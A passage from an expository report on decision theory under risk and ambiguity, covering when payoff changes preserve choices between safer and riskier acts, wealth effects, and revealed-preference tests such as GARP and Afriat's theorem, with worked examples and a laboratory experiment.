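Pease and Whitmeyer show that debt is safer than any other security, and that every other security is safer than a call option. They make the usual assumptions that neither the investor's payoff nor the firm's falls when cash flow rises, and that the investor receives between nothing and the whole cash flow. Debt pays as much as possible when cash flow is low. A call option pays nothing until cash flow reaches a threshold, then pays every dollar above it.

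### Making one act more attractive

Pease and Whitmeyer (2024), in *How to Make an Action Attractive*, keep b fixed and ask how someone can change a without losing anyone who prefers it to b. The act a no longer has to be the safer of the two. For risk-averse SEU maximizers, they prove that a change is certain to work if and only if

- a′ pays more than b in every state where a does, and
- a′ pays at least as much in every state as some mixture of a and b.

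To see why these conditions are enough, suppose someone prefers a to b. By independence, they also prefer a coin toss between a and b to b. In each state, the mixture of a and b pays the average of the toss's two possible payoffs, and a risk-averse person likes this at least as much as the toss. With regular preferences, the coin toss is unnecessary because convexity directly implies that the mixture is at least as good as b.

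So when b is the riskier act, making a riskier can guarantee that everyone who chose a over b still does, while making a safer can lead some of them to switch to b. The table compares two ways of changing a = (4, 6) when the alternative is b = (2, 10). The first person gives the high state a probability of ¾. They need 6, so they value each unit up to 6 at 1 and each further unit at 0.1. The second is the person from the earlier example, with utility x² and a probability of 0.13.

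| Act | Person who needs 6 | Person with utility x² |
|---|---|---|
| a = (4, 6) | 5.5 | 18.6 |
| b = (2, 10) | 5.3 | 16.5 |
| (3, 8), halfway to b | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| (5, 5), the safer version | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Both people prefer a to b. The first person no longer prefers a to b when a is replaced by the safer version, because it never pays the 6 they need. They still prefer the halfway version to b, as the theorem guarantees for anyone risk-averse, but the second person, who likes risk, does not. Pease and Whitmeyer show that if people may like risk, the only changes certain to preserve the preference over b are those that make a′ pay at least as much as a in every state, or at least as much as b in every state. a′ must also still pay more than b wherever a did.

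One application is a policy to help smokers quit. Suppose not trying to quit is worth 0, trying and relapsing is worth −4, and trying and succeeding is worth 6. The policymaker could penalize relapse and use the money to reward success. This would attract confident smokers but might deter others who would have tried without the policy. To avoid deterring anyone, the policy must not make relapse worse. If it also has to pay for itself on average, the policymaker must fund any help after a relapse by reducing the payoff from success.

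Halving both payoffs, for example, gives −2 and 3. This costs nothing on average if the policymaker puts the chance of success at 40%. But risk-neutral smokers decide only by the ratio of the two payoffs, so halving both doesn't change their choice, and any new attempts must come from risk-averse smokers.

The theorem can fail if people can pay to learn more about the state before they choose. Moving a toward b makes their payoffs more similar, so people have less reason to investigate. Someone who leans toward b might have investigated and sometimes chosen a, but now takes b without investigating. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that, with two states, people are guaranteed to choose a′ at least as often as a only if a′ pays at least as much as a in every state, or at least as much as b in every state. With three states, people may choose a′ less often than a even if a′ pays at least as much as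 a in every state. In one of their examples, raising a's payoff in one state reduces how often a person chooses it from 82.5% to 75%, because the change alters what they decide to learn about.

### When both acts change

When there are two states and only one act changes, the condition for regular preferences is also the exact condition for risk-averse subjective expected utility (SEU) maximizers, apart from ties. Assuming expected utility therefore adds almost nothing to what an observer can predict here, but it adds more when both acts change.

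Write a₀ for a's payoff in the low state and a₁ for its payoff in the high state, and likewise for the other acts. Whitmeyer proves that no risk-averse SEU maximizer moves from a to b if and only if

1. b′₀ ≤ b₀,
2. a′₁ ≥ a₁, and
3. (min{a′₀, a₀} − b′₀) / (a₀ − b₀) ≥ (b′₁ − a′₁) / (min{b′₁, b₁} − a₁).

The third inequality compares how much a's advantage has grown in the low state with how much b's has grown in the high state. It includes minimums because a very risk-averse person may place almost no value on money above a certain level.

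Suppose that both acts lose 1 in the low state and gain 1 in the high state, so that a changes from (4, 6) to (3, 7) and b from (2, 10) to (1, 11). The first two inequalities hold, and both sides of the third equal 1. For a concave utility function u, one can also see the result directly:

- In the low state, a's advantage goes from u(4) − u(2) to u(3) − u(1), which is at least as large.
- In the high state, b's advantage goes from u(10) − u(6) to u(11) − u(7), which is no larger.

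So a risk-averse SEU maximizer who prefers a to b also prefers a′ to b′, whatever their probabilities.

Someone with regular preferences can do the opposite. Let the value of an act (x₀, x₁) be the smaller of 5x₀ + 3x₁ and 1.1x₀ + 0.1x₁ + 34.3.

| Act | 5x₀ + 3x₁ | 1.1x₀ + 0.1x₁ + 34.3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (4, 6) | 38 | 39.3 | 38 |
| b = (2, 10) | 40 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| a′ = (3, 7) | 36 | 38.3 | 36 |
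| b′ = (1, 11) | 38 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

The person prefers a to b but b′ to a′. Their preferences are regular because both formulas increase when every payoff increases, and the minimum of two linear functions is concave.

The change lowers the value of act a by 2 units, because the first formula applies to a, but it lowers the value of act b by only 1. Under SEU with concave utility, b would lose at least as much value as a, because b has a lower payoff than a in the low state, where the change subtracts a unit, and a higher payoff in the high state, where the change adds one. With regular preferences, b's loss can be smaller than a's.

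The condition for regular preferences correctly does not rule out a switch here. It requires a′ to strictly dominate a mixture of a and b′, but the line between those two acts passes through (3, 7.67), above a′. If a′ were (3, 8), the condition would hold and nobody with regular preferences would switch.

The formula is artificial, but the smooth ambiguity model can produce the same reversal. Suppose a person has linear utility and puts a weight of 0.15 on a prior that gives the high state a probability of 0, and a weight of 0.85 on a prior that gives it 0.4. Let φ(t) equal t up to 5 and rise half as fast above 5. Then a is worth 4.68 and b about 4.64, while a′ is worth 4.36 and b′ 4.40.

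Maxmin expected utility with concave u cannot produce this reversal. All four acts pay more in the high state, so the worst prior for each is the one that makes the low state most likely. Among these acts, the person therefore behaves like an SEU maximizer with that prior. Observing the reversal rules out maxmin as well as SEU, at least for someone risk-averse.

### Changes in wealth

When the menu has more than two acts, it is enough that every pair meets the condition for regular preferences. (*The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) studies the related question of which payoff changes expand or shrink the set of undominated acts.) Whitmeyer also finds a necessary condition for a change never to move a risk-averse SEU maximizer to a riskier act. For any two states, among the acts that no other act dominates on those states, all but the safest must pay no more than before in the lower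 state, and all but the riskiest must pay no less than before in the higher state.

A change that raises every payoff violates the first part of this requirement, and one that lowers every payoff violates the second. Knowing only that a person is a risk-averse SEU maximizer is therefore not enough to predict how a change in wealth will affect their choice between a safer and a riskier act. Risk-averse SEU maximizers have regular preferences, so the four conditions alone are not enough for a prediction either.

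Two people show how a gain and a loss can have the same effect on the choice between (4, 6) and (2, 10). The first needs 3, so they value each unit up to 3 at 1 and each further unit at 0.1. They think the two states are equally likely. The second is the person who needs 6 and gives the high state a probability of ¾.

| Person | Change in wealth | Value of safer act | Value of riskier act |
|---|---|---|---|
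| Needs 3 | none | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Needs 3 | +1 | 3.30 | 3.40 |
| Needs 6 | none | 5.50 | 5.30 |
| Needs 6 | −1 | 4.50 | 4.98 |

An extra 1 guarantees the first person the 3 they need, even if they choose the riskier act. The second person, with 1 less, can no longer reach 6 with the safer act and has to choose the riskier one for a chance at it.

Many ordinary policies affect choices partly by changing people's wealth. Whitmeyer notes that taxes and subsidies often shift the payoffs of all acts in the same direction, so their effects on behaviour can't be robustly predicted. The effects of making an act more extreme are easier to predict. Doubling a risky asset's gains and tripling its losses, for example, never leads a risk-averse SEU investor to hold more of it.

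Whitmeyer also states that demand for insurance must increase if the price falls and the possible loss grows. This is true for a choice between one policy and no insurance, but it can fail when partial cover is available. The person from the start of the report has 10, in thousands of dollars, and may lose 8. If the price falls from 0.25 to 0.20 per unit of cover, full cover improves from (8, 8) to (8.4, 8.4) and half cover from (5, 9) to (5.2, 9.2).

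Suppose this person gives the loss a probability of 0.19, needs 5.2, and values each unit above that at only 0.1. At the old price, full cover is worth 5.480 and half cover 5.470. At the new price, full cover is worth 5.520 and half cover 5.524, so the price cut makes the person switch from full to half cover. The lower premium leaves them with just enough after a loss even with half cover. They would still switch if the possible loss were larger by a small enough amount.

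Predictions about wealth therefore need further assumptions. Under expected utility, the usual assumption is that absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, meaning that a person who becomes richer still accepts every bet they would have accepted before. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed in the 1960s that such a person puts more money into a risky asset as their wealth grows.

Raymond and Song (2026), in *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics Without Independence*, show that the corresponding assumption is not enough without expected utility. They study smooth preferences over lotteries with known odds. Someone with such preferences judges small changes to a lottery as an expected-utility maximizer would, but with a utility function that depends on the lottery they already have. Becoming richer changes that lottery, so the function changes too. A prediction therefore requires assumptions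 about both the function's shape for each lottery and how it changes between lotteries. For ambiguity, Raymond and Song credit Cherbonnier and Gollier with finding conditions under which richer people hold more of a risky asset in the smooth ambiguity and α-maxmin models.

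## What observed choices can reveal

The predictions in the last section assume regular preferences or SEU, and an observer may want to check that assumption against a person's actual choices. A single choice is almost useless for this, because nearly every choice that respects strong monotonicity also fits SEU. A series of purchases at different prices is more informative.

### One choice from a menu with every mixture

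Suppose that the menu contains every mixture of its acts, as it does when a person can buy any level of insurance cover. Someone with strongly monotone preferences never chooses an act x if another act on the menu strictly dominates it. This is enough to find a prior under which x has the highest expected payoff on the menu:

1. The menu is a convex set. So is the set of acts that strictly dominate x, and the two sets have no act in common.
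2. A straight line (a plane, if there are three states) therefore separates them. In other words, there are weights for the states, not all zero, such that no act on the menu has a higher weighted sum of payoffs than any act that strictly dominates x.
3. As in the earlier proof that V(a) is a minimum over priors, no weight is negative, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a prior.
4. Some of the acts that strictly dominate x pay only a tiny amount more than x, so no act on the menu can have a higher expected payoff than x under this prior.

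In the insurance example from the start of the report, each unit of cover adds 0.75 after a loss and costs 0.25 otherwise. A risk-neutral person who puts the chance of a loss at one quarter is indifferent between all levels of cover, so half cover is among their best choices. Another person may buy half cover because they dislike ambiguity, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from this purchase alone.

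The argument is a simple version of the complete class theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. In Wald's approach, a person chooses one plan at the outset for what to do after every possible observation, and the plan may use random devices. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows this approach may have preferences that conflict with SEU but always chooses as if maximizing SEU. This is true even of someone who uses Wald's own minmax rule, which ranks plans only by their worst case.

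Each of Ellsberg's choices, taken alone, fits subjective expected utility (SEU). Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red may think the unknown urn holds mostly black balls. We can rule this out only if they also prefer the known urn for a bet on black.

A maxmin person who puts the chance of red between 40% and 60% neither buys nor sells a small $1 bet on red at prices between 40 and 60 cents. An SEU maximizer with smooth utility and a sure income would refuse to trade at 45 cents only if they put the chance of red at 45%, and at 55 cents only if they put it at 55%. Someone who refuses at both prices therefore can't be an SEU maximizer of this kind.

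*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) points out that this reasoning requires the person to know the price when they trade. If investors instead place limit orders, which set in advance the prices at which they will buy or sell, everything an ambiguity-averse investor does also fits SEU. For example, an SEU maximizer who took the price as a sign of the odds would place the same order as the maxmin person. The SEU maximizer would give red a 45% chance if the price was 45 cents and a 55% chance if it was 55 cents.

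### One choice from a short list

Many menus are short lists without mixtures, such as three fixed insurance policies. With regular preferences, a person can still choose any act x that no other act on the list strictly dominates. Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, proves this by valuing each act y, apart from a constant, at

V(y) = min over states s of (yₛ − xₛ).

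The value of x is zero. Every other act on the list pays no more than x in at least one state, so its value is at most zero, and x is a best choice. V rises when every payoff rises, and it is concave because it is the minimum of linear functions, so the preferences are regular. They are also variational preferences with linear utility. Adding the highest payoff of x to V gives the variational formula, in which the cost of a prior is the highest payoff of x minus its expected payoff under that prior.

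SEU allows almost as many choices if the observer doesn't know the person's utility function. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, found the exact condition under which SEU rules out a choice, and Epstein restates it. SEU rules out choosing x if and only if, for every non-empty set B of states, some act on the list pays at least as much as x in every state in B and more in at least one. The act can be different for different sets.

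One direction is easy to prove. For any prior the person might have, let B be the set of states to which it gives positive probability. If the condition holds, some act does at least as well as x in every state in B and better in at least one, so it has a higher expected utility than x.

For the other direction, suppose that the condition fails for some set B. Let the person's utility be u(y) = −e^(−ky), and let their prior give each state in B a probability proportional to e^(kxₛ) and every other state zero. The expected utility of an act y is then a positive multiple of

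−Σ e^(k(xₛ − yₛ)),

where the sum runs over the states in B. For x, each term of the sum is 1. Any act that differs from x on B pays less than x in at least one state in B. If k is large enough, the term for that state alone is greater than the whole sum for x, so x is the better act.

A person chooses from the acts (2, 10), (4, 6) and (2.9, 7.9). With k = 1, the sums are 2.58, 7.02 and 2 respectively, so the person chooses (2.9, 7.9), which has the lowest sum. They are risk-averse and give the first state a probability of less than 1%.

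One act weakly dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. It follows from Börgers's theorem that an SEU maximizer can choose any act that no other act on the list weakly dominates. So a single choice can fit regular preferences but not SEU only if another act on the list weakly dominates the chosen one. For example, an SEU maximizer never chooses (1, 1) from a list that also contains (1, 2) and (2, 1), because they prefer (2, 1) to (1, 1) unless they are certain of the second state, and (1, 2) to (1, 1) unless they are certain of the first. The cautious person who looks only at the lowest payoff finds all three equally good and may choose (1, 1).

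Choosing a weakly dominated act does not always rule out SEU, since someone certain of the first state may choose (4, 5) over (4, 6). *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) extends Börgers's condition to games with several moves and suggests that experimenters use the result to test whether people are rational without making assumptions about their attitudes to risk. Epstein notes that the set of possible choices stays the same if SEU is replaced by any preference that depends only on the probability of each payoff and respects stochastic dominance. Allais's choices, for instance, can reveal a departure from SEU only when considered together.

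### How risk aversion affects what a person can choose

An observer who knows the person's utility function can rule out more. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, give an example with three acts whose payoffs, multiplied by 21, are (0, 21), (7, 7) and (21, 0). A risk-neutral SEU maximizer never chooses the sure 7, because whatever their prior, one of the other two acts has an expected payoff of at least 10.5. But if u(x) = √x, the sure 7 has a utility of 2.65, while each of the others has an expected utility of 2.29 at even odds. A person with this utility function chooses the sure 7 if they put the chance of the first state between about 0.42 and 0.58.

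If the utility function is known, an SEU maximizer can choose an act x unless some random choice among the other acts has a higher expected utility than x in every state. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove this in *Dominance and Optimality* by starting with an act x that is not best under any prior. For each prior, they list the expected utility of each other act minus that of x. Each list contains at least one positive number, because some other act is better than x under that prior. As the prior varies, the lists form a convex set, and a plane separates this set from the lists that contain no positive number. The slope of the plane gives each of the other acts a weight. Choosing among these acts at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, gives a higher expected utility than x under every prior, and therefore in every state.

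This explains why greater risk aversion can add to the acts a person might choose but never remove any. Suppose a person becomes more risk-averse, so that their new utility is a concave, increasing function φ of their old utility. If a random choice now beats x in every state, it also beat x before, because a less risk-averse person likes random choices at least as much. So if nothing beat an act before, the person might still choose it. In the example, someone who is sure enough of the first state still chooses (21, 0), however risk-averse they are, but they have to be surer than before.

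In *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, Weinstein (2016) independently found the same pattern in games. The set of strategies that players can justify, when each reasons about the other's reasoning, shrinks as they come to like risk and grows as they become more risk-averse, up to a limit under extreme risk aversion.

The effect can be large in a game, because what one player might do affects what the other might do. Epstein compares models of preference using a game with the following structure. One player chooses among the three acts, and the other chooses the state by moving left or right. The second player prefers left if the first takes the sure 7, and right otherwise. If both know that the first player is risk-neutral, the second concludes that the first will not take the 7, and so moves right. The first player foresees this and takes (0, 21). If the first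 player may instead have any regular preferences, they might take the 7, so the second player might move left. All six combinations of moves are then possible.

Battigalli and colleagues show that greater ambiguity aversion has the same effect as greater risk aversion in the smooth ambiguity model, but that the result does not extend to every cautious preference. If the list also includes a fourth act, (6, 18), a risk-neutral SEU maximizer who thinks the states equally likely chooses it, because its expected payoff is 12. With a suitable belief, anyone with smooth ambiguity preferences and a concave φ also chooses it. Someone who looks only at the lowest payoff among the states they think possible never does, although they are more ambiguity-averse than the others. If they think both states are possible, they prefer the sure 7, and if they are certain of one state, they prefer an act that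 pays 21 there. Someone who can hold any set of priors could still choose (6, 18) by holding only the prior with even odds.

*The comparative statics of dominance* finds all the changes in payoffs, measured in utility, that never add an act to the set of undominated acts, and all those that never remove one, whatever the finite list of acts and whichever states the person thinks possible. A change never adds an act if and only if it applies a strictly increasing, convex function to the payoffs in each state separately. Apart from some trivial cases in which payoffs become constant, a change never removes an act if and only if each state's function is increasing and concave. The functions may differ between states.

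A fallback option that an observer cannot see changes a person's behaviour in the same way as becoming less risk-averse. Becoming less risk-averse can only shrink the set of undominated acts, so a hidden fallback option does not explain why someone chooses a dominated act.

Concavity and convexity no longer matter if x is compared only with single acts, not with random choices among them. Applying any strictly increasing function to the utilities in each state leaves the set of undominated acts unchanged. The acts that regular preferences allow a person to choose from a short list therefore don't depend on how the observer measures utility.

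Models that fix the utility function but allow for ambiguity lie in between. *Choquet expected utility and never best choice* (2025) shows that, in the Choquet model with every capacity allowed, an act is never best if and only if a mixture of the other acts strictly dominates it after each of them has been adjusted to rank the states in the same order. In the list (2, 10), (4, 6) and (2.9, 7.9), all three acts already pay more in the second state, and the even mixture of the first two is (3, 8), which strictly dominates the third. With linear utility, someone with Choquet preferences therefore never chooses (2.9, 7.9), but someone with variational preferences may.

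### Purchases at different prices

Now suppose that a person repeatedly buys assets, each of which pays $1 in one state and nothing in the others. The prices and the budget change from one purchase to the next. The observer can draw two kinds of conclusion:

- If the person buys x when they could have afforded y, they find x at least as good as y.
- If y would have cost less than x, they find x strictly better. With the money left over, they could have bought an act that pays more than y in every state.

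The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of these conclusions shows that x is at least as good as y, no purchase shows that y is strictly better than x.

For example, suppose that a person makes these two purchases:

| Prices | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other act |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

At the first prices, the person could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on a third of a unit of each asset. They bought (1, 2) instead, so they strictly prefer it to (2, 1). By the same reasoning, the second purchase shows that they strictly prefer (2, 1) to (1, 2).

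No complete, transitive and strongly monotone preference is consistent with both purchases, but each purchase on its own is consistent with SEU. A risk-neutral person could make the first purchase if they gave the first state a probability of one third, or the second if they gave it two thirds.

### Why convexity adds nothing on straight budgets

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. His theorem, as stated in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007), is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the person could be maximizing a continuous, increasing and concave utility function.

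Afriat's function combines one linear formula for each purchase. Let xᵢ be the act that the person buys at prices pᵢ, and write pᵢ·y for the cost of act y at those prices. The function is

V(y) = min over purchases i of {Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·y − pᵢ·xᵢ)}.

The hard part of the proof is showing that, under GARP, there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ for which V(xᵢ) = Uᵢ for every purchase. The rest is simple. If the person could have afforded y when they bought xᵢ, then pᵢ·y is at most pᵢ·xᵢ, so V(y) is at most Uᵢ. So no act they could afford was better than the one they bought.

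Suppose, for instance, that a person buys (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and later, with more money, buys (10, 11) at prices (1, 2). They could have afforded (2, 1) the second time, but they could not have afforded (10, 11) the first time, so the purchases satisfy GARP. One function that fits them is

V(x, y) = min{4x + 2y − 10, x + 2y}.

The first budget was 5, so 2x + y was at most 5 for every affordable act. The first formula was therefore at most 0, its value at (2, 1). The second budget was 32, so the second formula was at most 32, its value at (10, 11).

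Completeness, transitivity and strong monotonicity imply GARP without convexity, and the utility function that Afriat's theorem constructs from purchases satisfying GARP is always concave. So if any preference that meets those three conditions fits a finite set of purchases, a regular preference fits them too. Convexity therefore adds no testable restriction when a person can buy any amount of each asset at fixed prices. For example, someone who cares only about the highest payoff has nonconvex preferences and spends everything on the cheapest asset. A risk-neutral SEU maximizer who thinks all states equally likely has convex preferences and does the same.

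Where an indifference curve bulges away from the origin, violating convexity, a person facing a straight budget line does best at a point on one side of the bulge or the other. Their purchases therefore never reveal the shape of the curve within the bulge.

Convexity becomes testable when menus leave out mixtures. Suppose a person chooses (100, 0) over (51, 51), and also (0, 100) over (51, 51). Under convexity, (50, 50), an equal mixture of the two bets, is at least as good as the worse of them, which the person finds at least as good as (51, 51). But (51, 51) pays more than (50, 50) in both states, so it is strictly better under monotonicity. The two choices therefore cannot satisfy all four conditions together. They can satisfy the three other than convexity, since a person who ranks bets only by their highest payoff would make both choices. Quantity discounts can also make convexity testable,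 because they bend the budget line inward. In 2009, Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli extended Afriat's theorem to budgets that are not straight.

### Testing narrower models

The purchases of (2, 1) and (10, 11) satisfy GARP but do not fit SEU. At the first prices, swapping the two payoffs to get (1, 2) would have saved money, so a person who assigns probabilities to the states must think the first state more likely. At the second prices, swapping (10, 11) for (11, 10) would have saved money, so the same person must think the second state more likely. This argument does not assume that the person dislikes risk.

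The purchases also rule out most of the models of ambiguity discussed above. With the first budget, the person could have bought a sure 5/3 but chose (2, 1), so they find (2, 1) at least as good. Any supporting belief at the sure 5/3 must therefore give (2, 1) an expected payoff of at least 5/3, which requires the first state to have a probability of at least ⅔. With the second budget, they could have bought a sure 32/3 but chose (10, 11), so any supporting belief at the sure 32/3 gives the first state a probability of at most ⅓.

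With smooth, concave utility, supporting beliefs are the same at every sure payoff in the maxmin, variational, multiplier and smooth ambiguity models, and in the Choquet model with Schmeidler's condition, so none of these models can explain both purchases. Regular preferences can, because they allow a person to act as if the first state were more likely when they are poor and less likely when they are rich. The reason may be that extra money in the first state is more useful to them when they are poor.

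Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a general test for SEU with risk aversion in 2015. Pease and Whitmeyer report that purchases fit this model exactly when they satisfy the "strong axiom of revealed subjective utility". The idea behind the axiom is to combine purchases so that the unknown probabilities cancel. Under SEU with smooth utility, someone who buys some of each asset makes the price ratio equal to the ratio of probability times marginal utility. For the two purchases above, this gives

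2 = (p₀/p₁) × u′(2)/u′(1) and 2 = (p₁/p₀) × u′(11)/u′(10),

where p₀ and p₁ are now the probabilities of the two states. Multiplying the equations removes the probabilities:

4 = u′(2)/u′(1) × u′(11)/u′(10).

If a person dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth no more to them when they have $2 than when they have $1, and no more when they have $11 than when they have $10. The right-hand side is then at most 1, so no such person can make both purchases. The axiom rules out every contradiction of this kind, however many purchases it takes for the probabilities to cancel.

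In 2016, Christopher Chambers, Echenique and Saito developed similar tests for maxmin and variational preferences. Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou published a method in 2020 that also covers people who like risk. Allowing for them matters more in tests of SEU than in tests of GARP, because concave utility does restrict what an SEU maximizer buys.

### What people buy in the laboratory

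Choi and colleagues ran an experiment with 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each participant made 50 purchases by choosing a point on a line, which a computer drew at random each time. The point's two coordinates were the numbers of tokens the participant would receive in each of two states. Participants received 50 cents per token for one of the 50 rounds. For 47 participants, the two states were equally likely. For the other 46, one state had a probability of one third. Everyone knew the odds, so the experiment concerned risk rather than ambiguity.

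People can violate GARP only if their budget lines cross, and in this experiment the lines crossed often. With 50 choices, even a fairly consistent person is likely to make some mistakes, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat proposed an index equal to the fraction to which one must shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. In the example with purchases of (1, 2) and (2, 1), the person spent 5 each time when the other act cost 4, so the index is 4/5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that there are no contradictions. Choi and colleagues report that most participants scored close to 1.

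The participants differed greatly in what they bought. Some of those who faced equal odds followed a clear rule:

| What the participant did | Preference that fits |
|---|---|
| Bought nearly equal payoffs at all prices | A higher lowest payoff is better |
| Spent about the same on each asset | SEU with logarithmic utility |
| Kept at least ten tokens in each state and spent the rest on the cheaper asset | SEU for someone who needs ten tokens and is risk-neutral above that |
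| Bought nearly equal payoffs when the prices were similar, and only the cheaper asset when they were far apart | An indifference curve with a kink at sure payoffs |

Only one participant followed the second rule and three followed the third, and most people's choices were much less regular. A risk-neutral person facing equal odds would always spend everything on the cheaper asset, but none of the participants who faced equal odds did so.

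The last pattern is hard to explain with SEU. With smooth utility and equal odds, an SEU maximizer buys a sure payoff only when the two prices are equal. Someone who values an act at 0.6 times its lower payoff plus 0.4 times its higher payoff buys a sure payoff whenever the more expensive asset costs less than one and a half times as much as the cheaper one, and otherwise buys only the cheaper one. The maxmin person with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 uses the same formula. But the participants knew the odds, so a better explanation is that they gave too much weight to the worse outcome, as in the rank-dependent model.

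Choi and colleagues used Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion to estimate a utility function for each participant that allows for such a kink. The kink was significant for more than half of the participants, and expected utility described the rest well. Similarly, John Hey and Chris Orme found in 1994 that expected utility fitted almost 40% of their subjects as well as its rivals did. In a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, people also divided money between risky assets. Most made nearly rational choices but systematically violated independence.

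The high consistency scores seem to conflict with the cycles that other researchers have found in choices between gambles. Part of the explanation may be that an experiment with two assets is a weak test of transitivity. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that, with only two goods, a person's purchases cannot form a longer cycle if no two of them contradict each other. Someone who followed the regret rule from the discussion of transitivity would pass such a test, because that rule cannot produce cycles when there are only two equally likely states.
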